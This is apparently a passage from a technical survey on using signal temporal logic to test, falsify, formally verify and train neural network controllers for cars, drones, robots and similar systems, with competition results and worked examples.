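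An STL formula can refer only to facts that a signal carries. Whether the driver ahead has noticed a red light may decide what is safe, but a formula can use that fact only if another component estimates it, and the formula then applies to the estimate. A formula also covers only the objects whose positions it is given. In *VernaCopter* (van de Laar, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a language model wrote STL for a simulated drone and a conventional optimiser computed the flight path. On an obstacle course, the drone reached its goal without a collision in all 50 trials. When the language model planned the path directly, the drone reached the goal in 23 of 45 trials and avoided collisions in 16. The formula combined "eventually inside the goal's box" with "always outside each obstacle's box", and the researchers gave the model the exact position of every box. On a real drone, a perception network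 might have to find those boxes in camera images. If it misses an obstacle, the formula has no term for that obstacle, and a flight that hits it can still satisfy the formula.

A formula is true or false of one trace, so it can't compare runs. To check that at most one run in a thousand ends in a collision, someone must count verdicts outside the formula. To check that two runs with nearly the same sensor readings get nearly the same brake command, someone must choose which runs to pair and combine each pair into a single trace with twice as many signals. The explanation "the car braked because the gap was small" also compares two runs, the actual one and another that may never have happened, in which the gap was larger and the controller did not brake.

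## Testing a black-box controller against a formula

The simplest test is to run the controller many times, record a trace of each run and compute the robustness of every requirement on every trace. The hard parts are turning hundreds of robustness values into a decision and choosing which runs to make.

### A regulator in the loop

In *SAFE-SMART*, Sanano, An and colleagues (2025) built a procedure around this test, and they later renamed the procedure ROVER. It divides the work between designers, who have the controller and can retrain it, and regulators, who see only recordings of its behaviour. The regulators write safety rules in English, translate them into STL by hand and check 100 simulated runs against them. They report which rules the controller breaks, how often and how badly. The designers then adjust the reward, the score that training pushes the controller to increase, retrain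 the controller and submit it for another 100 runs. The cycle repeats until compliance reaches the level the regulators want.

For each rule, the regulators condense the 100 robustness values into two main numbers:

`Total Robustness Value = ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ₁₀₀`

`Largest Robustness Value = min( ρ₁, ρ₂, …, ρ₁₀₀ )`

The total describes overall compliance. The value labeled "largest" is actually the lowest, so it describes the worst run. The tables in the revised version show the mean (the total divided by 100) and add the average robustness of the failing runs. Some rules matter more than others, so the regulators weight them when combining the results into a single safety score. They can also advise the designers to leave a rule for later if the controller mostly obeys it.

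Sanano and colleagues tried the procedure on two controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward. One drives a kart around an empty track in the video game Mario Kart. The other steers a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, to a random goal among obstacles.

| Rule | Runs that satisfied it, before → after | Mean robustness, before → after | Worst robustness, before → after |
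|---|---|---|---|
| Kart: stay below the speed limit | 30% → 83% | −0.13 → 10.08 | −12 → −10 |
| Kart: after leaving the track, return within 60 time steps | 8% → 99% | −17.4 → 0.8 | −19 → −19 |
| Kart: after starting a sharp turn, don't accelerate until it levels out | 87% → 95% | −0.06 → 0.55 | −2.14 → −2.14 |
| Robot: after turning sharply, turn gently again within 50 steps | 9% → 36% | −0.01 → −0.005 | −0.03 → −0.03 |
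| Robot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% → 54% | −0.40 → −0.14 | −1.66 → −0.88 |
| Robot: if within 0.5 metres of an obstacle, move away within 50 steps | 45% → 67% | 0.02 → 0.1 | −0.23 → −0.22 |

The two columns show results before and after the designers changed the penalties used in training. They raised the kart's penalties for speeding and for leaving the track, and gave the robot a new penalty for jerky turning and a larger one for coming close to obstacles. The share of runs that satisfied a rule rose by 39.5 percentage points on average. The revised paper gives the improvement in the robot's turning as 53%, but a rise from 9% to 36% is 27 points. On a real TurtleBot3 moving at half speed in a smaller arena, the retrained controller took a smoother path than the original, though it turned more often than it had in simulation.

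It is less clear how much of this is due to the formulas. The robot's original controller had trained for only 500 episodes, and Sanano and colleagues call it under-trained. The retrained controller had a few hundred more. It reached the goal on time three times as often, although neither change to the reward involved time. Smoother turning may have made the robot faster, but the extra training may have done so too. Separating the two effects would require a third controller, trained for as long as the second but on the original reward.

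The summary numbers also need careful reading. The kart's original mean for the speed limit was close to zero (−0.13) because 70% of the runs broke the limit, by 11.45 on average, while the rest stayed below it by about 26 on average. For the track rule, the average and worst violations are both −19, so every failing run scored exactly −19. A kart that returned one step late would get the same score as one that never returned. The highest speed reached is also unclear. The first version of the paper sets the limit at 900 metres a minute and the revised version sets it at 90 kilometres an hour, which is a different speed. Both report a worst violation of −12, which is about 1% over the limit in the first version and 13% over in the revised one.

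All 100 kart runs began under identical conditions and differed only because the controller chooses its actions partly at random. Repeating ordinary runs like this reveals common failures but may miss rare ones, so engineers search for those deliberately.

### Searching for a violation

Falsification uses robustness as a score to push down. If M stands for a simulator of the closed loop, the task is to

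`minimise ρ( φ, M(x₀, u), 0 ) over starting states x₀ and input signals u`

The inputs here are whatever the outside world does to the system. For the cruise controller, the search might vary the initial gap and the speed of the car ahead. The network's weights stay fixed. The procedure is a loop:

1. Choose the starting states and inputs that the search may use, with a range for each.
2. Describe each input signal by a few numbers, such as its values at evenly spaced moments, and let the simulator fill in the rest.
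3. Pick a set of numbers, simulate, and compute the robustness of the trace.
4. If the robustness is negative, stop. The numbers are a counterexample.
5. Otherwise, use the scores so far to pick a new set that might score lower, and go back to step 3. Give up when the budget of simulations runs out.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) works through an example with a simulated car that has an automatic transmission. The requirement is `G[0,20] (speed ≤ 120)`, so the robustness is 120 minus the top speed in the first 20 seconds. The car always starts at rest, so only the pedals vary. Seven numbers set the throttle over 50 seconds and three set the brake.

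Suppose the search first tries full throttle at the first three settings, none afterwards, and no braking. The highest speed in the first 20 seconds is 119.6, so the robustness is about +0.4. The car passes 120 shortly afterwards, but the formula covers only the first 20 seconds. The search then tries full throttle throughout. The car reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds, so the robustness is about −0.2 and the search stops.

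Anyone with the simulator can easily check a counterexample by replaying the ten numbers. The counterexample does not show how often the violation would occur in use.

### Tools and recent results

Many newer tools build on two older toolboxes, S-TaLiRo and Breach, which provide the basic functions for simulation, monitoring and search. Ψ-TaLiRo is a Python version of S-TaLiRo. VerifAI, from the University of California, Berkeley, is designed for systems with machine-learning components and can vary features of a simulated scene, such as the position of another car.

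Researchers compare falsification tools in ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition. Each tool gets ten runs per requirement, normally with up to 1,500 simulations per run. Two of the systems have neural network controllers. In one, the controller holds a levitating magnet at a changing target position. The main requirement, NN, follows the recovery pattern from the previous section: whenever the magnet strays from its target by more than a small tolerance, it must return within 2 seconds and stay there for 1 second. NNβ is the same rule with a looser tolerance. NNx requires the magnet to rise above 3.2 and then settle near 2. In the other system, a steam condenser is controlled by a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. Its requirement, SC, is that the pressure stays between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35.

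The table gives the number of runs out of ten that found a violation and, in brackets, the mean number of simulations in the successful runs. The results for FReaK come from *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), and those for random sampling and the tool ForeSee come from *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026). The last column shows results for LLM-Falsifier, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' tool, which had only 100 simulations per run.

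| Requirement | Random sampling | FReaK, 2025 | ForeSee, 2026 | LLM-Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 10 (38.6) | 10 (2.0) | 10 (72.9) | 1 (97.0) |
| NNβ | 0 | 10 (30.9) | 9 (326.1) | 0 |
| NNx | 0 | 10 (192.3) | 0 | 10 (1.0) |
| SC | 0 | 10 (45.1) | 0 | 0 |

These results are from the version of the competition in which each tool chooses its own input signal shapes, so the tools did not all search the same set of inputs.

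FReaK is far ahead. It fits a simpler model to the simulations so far, computes the states that this model can reach, and finds the input for which the model predicts the lowest robustness. It then tries that input on the real system and, if there is no violation, uses the new trace to improve the model for the next attempt. FReaK did not enter in 2026, and none of the tools that entered could falsify SC.

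On NN, random sampling needed fewer simulations than ForeSee. About one random input in 39 violates the requirement, and a more sophisticated search helps little when violations are that common.

LLM-Falsifier prompts a language model with the formula, the names of the inputs and the results of earlier attempts, and the model proposes the next input to try. It ranked first, or tied for first, on 14 of 21 requirements against the 2025 competitors, and on six of them it found a violation with its first simulation in every run. For the speed limit above, one model's reasoning began "Need high throttle and low brake". The magnet and the condenser offer fewer such clues, and the method mostly failed there, though the smaller budget may also have contributed. NNx is a puzzling exception. A smaller language model also succeeded at the first attempt when the prompt left out the formula and referred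 to the inputs only by number, so knowledge about magnets can't be the explanation. Perhaps the model's first guess is a very regular signal, which random sampling would almost never produce.

Another language-model tool, GLLMPro, entered the 2026 competition. In the version with a fixed input format, it found violations on NNβ in all ten runs, and no other tool found them in more than five.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a tool's success rate. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) reports a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 93% for a tool that succeeded in seven of ten runs. Simulation counts also leave out the time spent deciding what to simulate. According to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), the most successful tool of 2019 needed only one simulation on some problems, but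 only after training. LLM-Falsifier took about 82 seconds per attempt on the transmission problems with its strongest model.

The organisers replay the inputs that participants submit, and the replay doesn't always confirm the violation. FalCAuN samples signals only at discrete times, so it can report that an event never happened when it happened between samples. Other discrepancies came from rounding in the results files.

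### Why robustness can mislead the search

Robustness was designed to measure a margin, and a good margin can be a poor guide to where to look next.

One reason is that robustness depends only on the most extreme moment. Under the floor rule, a run in which the gap is 6 metres throughout and a run in which it is 40 metres except for a single reading of 6 both have a robustness of +1. If the search finds an input that narrows the gap at every other moment of the second run, but never below 6 metres, the score doesn't change, so the search gets no signal of progress. In the speed-limit example, the last two throttle settings come too late to affect the score.

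Replacing the minimum with an average lets every moment affect the score, but the average can be positive even when the trace violates the rule. On the gap trace from the first section, the mean of gap − 5 is about +3.2, although the floor rule is false. A search guided by an average therefore still needs ordinary robustness to decide when to stop. Researchers have also proposed smoother formulas that are intermediate between a minimum and an average.

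Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues keep the minimum and also tell the language model when it occurred and the signal values at that time. In a test with a smaller model, this cut the mean number of simulations on one transmission requirement from 15.3 to 9.7. But on a requirement about a line of cars, successful runs fell from three to none.

Units cause a different problem. Another requirement for the transmission is

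`( G[0,30] (rpm < 3000) ) → ( G[0,4] (speed < 35) )`

To violate the formula, the car must keep its engine speed below 3,000 revolutions per minute and still reach a speed of 35 within 4 seconds. The robustness is the larger of two numbers, the highest engine speed minus 3,000 and 35 minus the car's top speed in the first 4 seconds. When the highest engine speed is more than 35 revolutions per minute over the limit, the car's speed has no effect on the robustness. For example, if the engine reaches 3,400, the robustness is 400 whether the car reached a speed of 34 or never moved.

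An engineer can rescale both quantities, for instance by dividing each by its usual range, but the choice of ranges also affects the search. ForeSee avoids comparing the quantities directly by measuring robustness for one part of the formula and treating the other parts as true or false. It chooses which part to measure through a second search, which has its own settings and uses up simulations. On this requirement, ForeSee needed 56.8 simulations on average in 2025 and 108.2 in 2026, while random sampling needed 74.4, so ForeSee has no clear advantage here.

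A search guided by robustness has no direction to follow where the robustness is flat. For example, one of the gear requirements says that whenever the car shifts into first gear, it must stay there for 2.5 seconds. Because the car is either in first gear or not, the robustness stays at a fixed value such as 0.5, however close the car came to shifting out too early. LLM-Falsifier never falsified this requirement, while random sampling did so in one run out of ten, after 923 simulations.

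People can supply the missing direction by studying the model and writing a separate score by hand. For the transmission model, the score used with the tool ATheNA rewards throttle settings close to 35%, 0% and 50% at the first three moments, and robustness had a weight of zero for this requirement. In 2026 ATheNA found a violation in five runs out of ten. Writing such a score requires someone to examine the model's internals, which is impossible if the system really is a black box. FReaK found a violation in every run, after 8.7 simulations on average, by learning a model from the traces. This requires extra computation between simulations, and the learned model may be wrong, so each candidate has to be checked on the real system.

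### What a run of passes supports

Suppose engineers draw n test runs independently from a fixed distribution of conditions, and none violates the formula. If a single run violates it with probability p, the chance that all n runs pass is (1 − p)ⁿ.

A value of p is excluded at 95% confidence if it would make such a clean record unlikely, with a chance of 5% or less:

`(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)`

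For p = 0.01, this gives −2.9957 / −0.01005 = 298.07, so n must be at least 299. The chance of a clean record is 5.004% with 298 runs and 4.95% with 299. A clean record is even less likely for any p above 1%, so 299 passes also rule out those values.

As a rule of thumb, n runs without a violation exclude violation probabilities of about 3/n or more. Excluding one violation in a thousand takes 2,995 runs, and excluding one in a million takes about 3 million. In the first version of the evaluation, the retrained kart finished its lap on time in all 100 runs, which excludes only failure rates of about 3% or more. It broke the track rule once in 100 runs, which excludes only violation rates of about 4.7% or more.

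The 95% is a property of the testing method. If the true violation rate were 1% or higher, at most one test campaign in twenty would produce 299 passes in a row. That guarantee weakens if engineers test, retrain and test again until a controller passes. If every retrained version still fails in 1% of runs, each has a 5% chance of passing the campaign, and after 14 versions there is about a 50% chance that at least one has passed.

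Everything also depends on where the test runs come from. In ARCH-COMP, random sampling never violated the speed limit of 120 in ten runs of 1,500 simulations each. Those 15,000 passes exclude a violation probability of 0.02% or more, and the bound is correct for pedal settings drawn uniformly at random. But a driver who holds the accelerator to the floor for 20 seconds breaks the limit every time, and drivers do that far more often than a random number generator picks several high throttle settings in a row with the brake off. A bound from one distribution doesn't carry over to another. (Conformal prediction, which gives guarantees for a system while it runs, relies on a similar assumption.)

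A run in which the gap never falls below 5 metres passes the recovery rule vacuously. To bound how often the controller fails to recover, we therefore need 299 runs in which the gap does fall below 5 metres.

A falsification search that finds no violation does not provide the same bound, however many simulations it used. The derivation multiplies 1 − p by itself n times, which is valid only if the runs are independent draws from the distribution. A search picks each input based on earlier scores. It may use 1,400 of its 1,500 simulations on small variations of one unpromising input, and those runs give almost no information about the rest of the range.

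A failed search for a violation can be misleading, as the steam condenser benchmark (SC) shows. In 2026, four tools searched for a violation of SC, with ten runs each, and found none, even though FReaK had found one in every run in 2025. The 2026 results were the same for SB2, a synthetic benchmark built from a recurrent neural network, but no tool had falsified SB2 in 2025 either. SB2 may have no violations, or the tools tried so far may have missed them.

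One entrant, Part-X, attaches a statistical bound to its search. It fits a statistical model to the robustness values it has computed and uses the model to estimate what share of the possible inputs violates the requirement. For SC, the upper bound on that share was zero at 95% confidence. The bound was also zero for a requirement on the line of cars, even though Part-X had falsified that requirement in nine runs out of ten. Khandait and colleagues report these bounds without analysing them.

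Search and random sampling work best one after the other. Engineers can first search for violations and fix what they find, then draw a fresh set of random runs of the final controller and use only those to compute the bound on the probability of a violation. Violations are still possible even when this bound is very small, and only a proof that covers all behaviours can rule them out.

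## Proving that a neural network controller satisfies a formula

A proof covers every run from a chosen set of starting states, including runs that nobody thought to simulate. It also requires inputs that testing does not. *Closing the Loop* (2026) lists them in its problem definition: the network, the equations of the plant, the starting states, the possible disturbances to the plant, the length and number of time steps, the goal, and the unsafe states at each step.

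The proving software reads every weight in the network. If a company shares only recordings of its controller's behaviour, others can test the controller but can't prove that it satisfies the formula. An engineer learns from the proof that the formula holds, but not why the network brakes when it does.

A proof also needs equations for the plant and applies only to those equations, whereas a test can run on a real car or on a simulator whose code nobody has read. A standard cruise-control benchmark requires the gap to stay above 10 metres plus 1.4 times the speed for 5 seconds. A proof for this benchmark covers every starting gap between 79 and 100 metres, but only one fixed braking command for the car ahead.

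### Pushing a set of states around the loop

The usual method is reachability analysis, which follows a whole set of states at once:

1. Start with the set of all permitted starting states.
2. Compute bounds on the network's commands over the entire set.
3. Put the set and those bounds through the plant equations for one control period, to get a set that contains every state the system could reach.
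4. Repeat the two previous steps until the horizon. The sets together form a tube around all possible traces.
5. Check the formula on the tube.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses this alternation between controller and plant, with each command held constant until the next one.

Exact reachable sets are usually too complicated to compute, so the software over-approximates each one with a larger set of a simpler shape. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, no real run can reach one. If it does contain unsafe states, either the controller is unsafe or the states added by the approximation caused a false alarm.

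A controller with one measurement is enough to produce such a false alarm. Suppose it aims for a gap of 10 metres and each second changes the gap by half the remaining difference. A network with two neurons can do this:

`u = 0.5 · ReLU(10 − gap) − 0.5 · ReLU(gap − 10), and the next gap is gap + u`

ReLU, the most common building block of these networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The gap starts between 8 and 12 metres, and the formula to prove is the floor rule, `G[0,3] (gap ≥ 5)`. It is plainly true, because the gap only moves closer to 10. The simplest form of reachability analysis keeps just a lowest and a highest value for each quantity:

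| | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True range of the gap | 8 to 12 | 9 to 11 | 9.5 to 10.5 | 9.75 to 10.25 |
| Computed range of the gap | 8 to 12 | 7 to 13 | 5.5 to 14.5 | 3.25 to 16.75 |
| Computed range of u | −1 to 1 | −1.5 to 1.5 | −2.25 to 2.25 | |

At t = 0 the lowest gap is 8 and the lowest command is −1, so the software computes that the next gap could be as low as 7. But the network outputs −1 only when the gap is 12. Because the software treats the gap and the command as independent, its computed range of gaps grows by half every second, while the true range shrinks by half. At t = 3 the computed range extends below 5 metres, so the proof fails, though it would have succeeded with a horizon of 2 seconds.

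Splitting the starting set helps. If the software analyses 8 to 10 and 10 to 12 separately, the computed gap never falls below 6.5 metres within 3 seconds, which proves the rule. The number of boxes to analyse rises quickly with the number of measurements. For example, cutting each of six ranges into eight pieces gives 262,144 boxes.

The software can also track how the command depends on the gap. If it writes the gap as 10 + 2s, where s lies between −1 and 1, then the command is −s and the next gap is exactly 10 + s. Modern tools use more elaborate versions of this idea, such as Taylor models, which combine a polynomial with an error interval. Some error returns whenever a ReLU switches between its two modes inside the set, because the software then has to enclose the ReLU's bent graph between straight lines.

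Formulas with "eventually" can be hard to prove from reachable sets, even when the sets are exact. Suppose one starting state leads to gaps of 12 and then 8 metres, and another leads to gaps of 8 and then 12. Both traces satisfy `F[0,1] (gap ≥ 10)`, but the set at each moment contains a gap of 8, so the whole set never satisfies the predicate at once. Proving the formula requires knowing which earlier state leads to which later one.

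### Turning the formula into a network

Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, keep that information by computing the robustness of the formula directly from the starting state. Robustness uses only predicates, minimums and maximums, and a ReLU can express both of the latter:

`min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)`

`max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)`

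If a is 7 and b is 4, the minimum is 7 − ReLU(3) = 4 and the maximum is 4 + ReLU(3) = 7. With a and b swapped, both ReLUs output 0 and the answers are the same. (Hashemi and colleagues use a version with four ReLUs per pair, which computes the same values.)

The network computes an "always" over many moments by taking minimums in pairs, round by round. For the recovery rule on the gap trace from the first section, the last step took the minimum of 7, 4, 1 and 1. The network takes the minimum of 7 and 4 and the minimum of 1 and 1, then takes the minimum of the results, 4 and 1, and outputs the robustness, +1. Doubling the length of the recording adds only one round to each such calculation, so the depth of the network grows slowly. The network needs no training because its weights follow from the formula.

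The next step is to join this network to the controller and the plant. If the plant is linear or also a ReLU network, the software can chain together copies of the controller and plant, one pair for each time step. Each stage passes on all earlier states and adds the next one, because evaluating the formula requires the complete trace. The result is one large network that takes the starting state as input and outputs the robustness of the run that follows. If the output is positive for every permitted starting state, the controller satisfies the formula. In the example with gaps of 12 and 8, the output is +2 for both starting states, so the difficulty with "eventually" disappears.

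Hashemi and colleagues used two variants of reachability analysis to find the range of outputs. The exact variant splits the set in two at every ReLU that could be in either mode. This makes the network linear on each piece, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially. The approximate variant encloses both modes in one larger set. The layers in the table are those that compute the trace plus those that compute the formula.

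| Problem | Time steps | Layers | Exact range of robustness | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable system: reach a region, avoid two others | 100 | 900 + 15 | 0.0150 to 0.0161 (1,167 s) | −0.0319 to 0.0256 (35 s) |
| Three-variable system: same kind of task | 50 | 400 + 14 | 0.00576 to 0.00581 (1,903 s) | −0.0308 to 0.0136 (43 s) |
| Cruise control, learned plant | 53 | 265 + 9 | 15.9 to 38.5 (260 s) | 11.7 to 41.7 (24 s) |
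| Cruise control, linear plant | 53 | 159 + 9 | 17.1 to 39.0 (139 s) | 17.1 to 39.0 (5.5 s) |
| Visit four regions in sequence | 35 | 70 + 18 | 0.103 to 0.146 (2,369 s) | |
| Same, with the last time window one step later | 36 | 72 + 18 | −0.327 to 0.104 (1,023 s) | |

In the first two problems the formula is true, but the approximate method can't prove it, just as in the one-dimensional example. The negative number in the last row, however, comes from the exact method, so some starting state violates the formula.

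The controllers were small. The one for cruise control had three hidden layers of 20 neurons. For another controller, the exact method was practical only after Hashemi and colleagues split the starting set into 25 pieces. Each piece took between 6 seconds and 53 minutes, and all 25 took about 4.3 hours in total.

The cruise-control formula has the same form as the recovery rule. Whenever the gap is below 10 metres plus 1.4 times the speed, it must exceed 12 metres plus 1.4 times the speed within three steps, or 0.3 seconds. The proved robustness of at least 15.9 is suspiciously large. A car that had fallen below the first limit could reach that value only if its gap, minus 1.4 times its speed, grew by about 18 metres in 0.3 seconds. No car can do that, so the gap almost certainly never falls below the first limit from these starting states, and the proof is vacuous. It does show that the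 modelled car never gets too close, but whether the controller can recover remains unknown.

For networks built from smooth functions instead of ReLUs, Hashemi and colleagues combined sampling with a Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on how fast the robustness can change as the starting state moves. Suppose the robustness is at least 0.5 at every corner of a box and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. If the box measures less than 0.25 diagonally, the robustness must be positive everywhere inside it. The method splits any box that fails this check and tries again. A toy problem took 90 seconds. For one second of drone flight, they divided the starting set into 64 boxes, most of which took about 40 minutes each. The method gave no conclusive results for plants described by general nonlinear differential equations, because the computed bounds were far too high.

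### When the plant is itself a learned model

Most of the plants in that table are neural networks, trained on a million or more examples. Hashemi and colleagues generated the examples from known equations, but the method is meant for systems without known equations. The proof applies to the learned plant, so extending it to the real plant requires a bound on the difference between them.

Let ε be the largest error the model makes in predicting one step, and let L be the most that one step of the modelled loop can magnify the distance between two states. After k steps, the real state and the predicted one can differ by up to

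`ε · (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)`

The two-variable problem has 100 steps and a proved robustness of at least 0.0150. The following limits assume that each predicate's value changes no faster than the state. If L is 1, the difference can reach 100ε, so the proof carries over only if ε is below 0.00015. If L is 1.05, the difference can reach about 2,610ε, so ε must be below 0.000006.

The bound ε has to hold at every state the real system visits, including states missing from the training data, so a low average error on that data is not enough. For a real machine, the bound has to come from physical knowledge or from an assumption about how abruptly the machine's behaviour can change between measured points. If engineers have such a bound, they can add a disturbance of size up to ε to the plant and prove the formula for every disturbance in that range. The disturbance widens the tube at every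 step, which makes the proof harder.

Time raises a similar problem because Hashemi and colleagues check the formula only at the sampling moments, which are 0.1 seconds apart in the cruise-control example. They leave the behaviour between samples to a separate error analysis.

### What current tools can prove

ARCH-COMP, the competition that included falsification tools, has a separate category for proofs about neural network controllers. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks in this category (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026). Most benchmarks had simple requirements, which were to reach, stay inside or avoid a region within a fixed time. The table shows six of the benchmarks and the three tools that use the standard arrangement, in which the network updates its command at fixed intervals.

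| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 5 s | proved (3.2 s) | proved (2.9 s) | proved (0.5 s) |
| Drone with 12 state variables, reach a height and stay there, 5 s | proved (33 s) | proved (3,466 s) | not proved |
| Robot passing an obstacle, ordinary training, 6 s | proved (412 s) | proved (135 s) | not proved |
| Same robot, training on sets of states | proved (2.3 s) | proved (22 s) | proved (7.6 s) |
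| Double pendulum, 1 s | not proved | proved (67 s) | proved (825 s) |
| Spacecraft docking, 40 s | not proved | no result | not proved |

The drone result is a clear advance. In *POLAR-Express* (2023), most of the other tools failed on a similar problem, and one stopped after almost five hours on the first step. Progress from 2025 to 2026 was smaller. Both competitions used the same benchmarks, and the tools that entered both proved essentially the same ones, although JuliaReach became much faster on several. The controllers have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

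When a proof fails, the tools often succeed on a smaller problem, sometimes a much smaller one. JuliaReach proved the drone requirement when six of the starting values varied by ±0.004 instead of ±0.4, which reduces the set of starting states to a trillionth of its original volume.

The way a controller is trained affects how hard it is to verify. The two robot controllers have the same size and task, but one was trained on sets of nearby states instead of single states. CORA took 2.3 seconds to verify the controller trained on sets and almost seven minutes to verify the other.

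The fourth tool, immrax, treats the network as if it updated its command continuously. On a single pendulum whose controller actually updates every 0.05 seconds, the other three tools proved the requirement and immrax found a violation, even though the weights and physics were identical. Both results can be correct because they apply to different models of the control loop, but only the model with updates every 0.05 seconds matches the actual controller.

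### Safety without a time limit

A proof that a car is safe for 5 seconds doesn't rule out a crash in the sixth. Extending the time horizon step by step eventually fails because the over-approximation keeps growing. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a method that removes the time limit. It uses differential dynamic logic, a language for proving statements about programs that interact with systems described by differential equations.

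VerSAILLE begins with a control envelope, a rule that states which commands are acceptable in each situation without choosing among them. For cruise control, full braking is always acceptable, and other commands are acceptable if they leave enough room to brake later. Engineers prove, with the help of a theorem prover, that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe forever. The proof rests on an invariant, a condition that remains true once it is true:

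`gap > 0 and 2 · B · gap ≥ v²`

Here v is the speed of the car relative to the one in front, and B is the strongest braking available. The condition means that the car still has room to slow to the speed of the one in front. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, the gap must be at least 10 metres. If the condition holds now, and every acceptable command preserves it until the next decision, then it holds at every later decision.

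Only the last step of the proof involves the network. Software turns the envelope into inequalities between measurements and commands, then checks that the network's command satisfies them in every state where the invariant holds. The check requires a single pass through the network and no simulation of the plant, so errors don't build up from one time step to the next.

Teuber and colleagues first applied it to a cruise controller with four layers of 64 neurons and found unsafe commands for about 3% of its inputs. They retrained the network on more of those situations. The new version was provably safe except at very small gaps, where a backup controller would have to brake. The proof took 124 seconds. They also tried four reachability tools on the original network, using 0.009% of the states. Only one succeeded, and it proved that the network stays safe for a tenth of a second.

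The method also finds faults that testing misses. A network trained to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind completed a test run of 30,000 time steps without a crash. The analysis found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the network's input space, because some very rare sequences of random gusts would push the airship into an obstacle.

The largest case was a set of eight networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Each had 270 neurons and handled a different previous piece of advice. For cases where the other aircraft flies level, Teuber and colleagues proved two of the networks safe and found thousands of unsafe regions in each of the others. In one example, the pilot has been advised to climb, the network reverses the advice, and the aircraft nearly collide 6 seconds later.

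A guarantee that holds forever still depends on the plant model. In the cruise-control example, the car in front drives at a constant speed. The maximum braking is set to 100, which would be about ten times what an ordinary car can manage if the units are metres and seconds. A proof about a real car would need a new envelope that allows for the car in front braking, and finding one takes expertise. Aircraft collision avoidance already had a published envelope, but many systems have none.

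### Why its developers prefer another logic to STL

Teuber and colleagues chose differential dynamic logic because it can handle unlimited time and differential equations without exact solutions, and because engineers have already used it to prove many envelopes. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch compares STL directly with differential game logic, a relative of differential dynamic logic that also models an opponent, and argues that STL requires "careful manual phrasing of predictive safety conditions".

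The ISO 34502 formulas illustrate the objection. "The cars never touch" is easy to write, but it is violated only when the cars collide, which is too late for a warning. Reimann and colleagues therefore had to write the RSS braking distance into their formulas by hand. In Mitsch's approach, an engineer writes only "the gap is above zero" and a model of the cars, and the proof produces the condition on braking distance. If the model changes, the proof has to be redone, which exposes a condition that no longer fits. An expression written into an STL formula by hand would remain even if it no longer fit the model.

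Mitsch also objects that the results of reachability tools can be trusted only if a large amount of code is correct, whereas a theorem prover can rely on a small core.

These arguments are strongest for requirements that something never happen. STL expresses deadlines more directly. The recovery rule takes one line in STL, whereas in differential dynamic logic an engineer would have to add a timer to the model to express the rule's two-second limit. STL formulas can also be checked against any recording, even without a plant model.

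### Training a network to satisfy a formula

Some methods use the formula during training but do not claim to prove anything about the finished controller. Robustness is a number, so training can try to increase it by computing the robustness of a trace, calculating how a small change in each weight would affect it, and adjusting the weights. Many implementations replace the minimum and maximum with smoother functions so that more than one moment affects the result.

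In *GradSTL*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) used the theorem prover Isabelle to define STL robustness and its derivative. They proved that the sign of the computed robustness agrees with the truth of the formula and that the derivative is correct, then automatically generated a program from the proved definitions. The program handles all of STL, including nested time bounds and "until", on recordings with irregular gaps between samples.

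The guarantee covers GradSTL's calculation, so if GradSTL returns a positive number for a trace, that trace satisfies the formula at its sampled moments. The network that produced the trace may still violate the formula from a starting state that wasn't used in training. A high score on training traces is weaker evidence than finding no violations in new tests, because training adjusted the weights to do well on those traces.

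BarrierNet instead adds a final layer that corrects the network's commands. As a simplified example, suppose the gap must stay above 5 metres and a rule lets the controller use up at most half of the remaining margin each second, so the margin never reaches zero. If the gap is 6 metres, the gap one second later must be at least 5.5 metres. If the network's command would shrink the gap by 2 metres, the layer replaces it with one that shrinks it by 0.5 metres.

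This guarantees that every run meets the requirement, whatever the weights are, provided the plant model inside the layer is right and an acceptable command exists at every moment. Chevallier and colleagues describe a version for STL that Liu, Xiao and Belta published in 2023. It leaves out "until" and covers only tasks of reaching or avoiding circular regions.

### Learned reachability

A neural network can also replace the reachability calculation. In *Signal Temporal Logic Evaluation and Synthesis Using Deep Reachability Analysis*, Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026) trained one to predict the starting states from which a vehicle can complete a mission written in STL. In one mission, the vehicle had to wait for 5 seconds at either of two waypoints, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. A conventional program took 39.5 seconds to compute the starting states for this mission, and the trained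 network took 0.038 seconds.

The set contains every starting state from which some sequence of commands would satisfy the formula. An engineer can use it to reject an impossible mission or to choose where to start, but not to certify a particular neural network controller, which may issue other commands and fail to satisfy the formula.

The prediction is also only an estimate. Choi and colleagues penalised the network during training for labelling impossible starting states as possible, which makes such errors less likely but does not limit their size. They checked 100 random starting states in a simulation without disturbances, and every prediction was correct. By the calculation for a test record with no errors, this excludes error rates of about 3% or more. A conventional over-approximation includes every state that the modelled system can reach, though it may be slow and far too cautious.

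## Monitoring a controller while it runs

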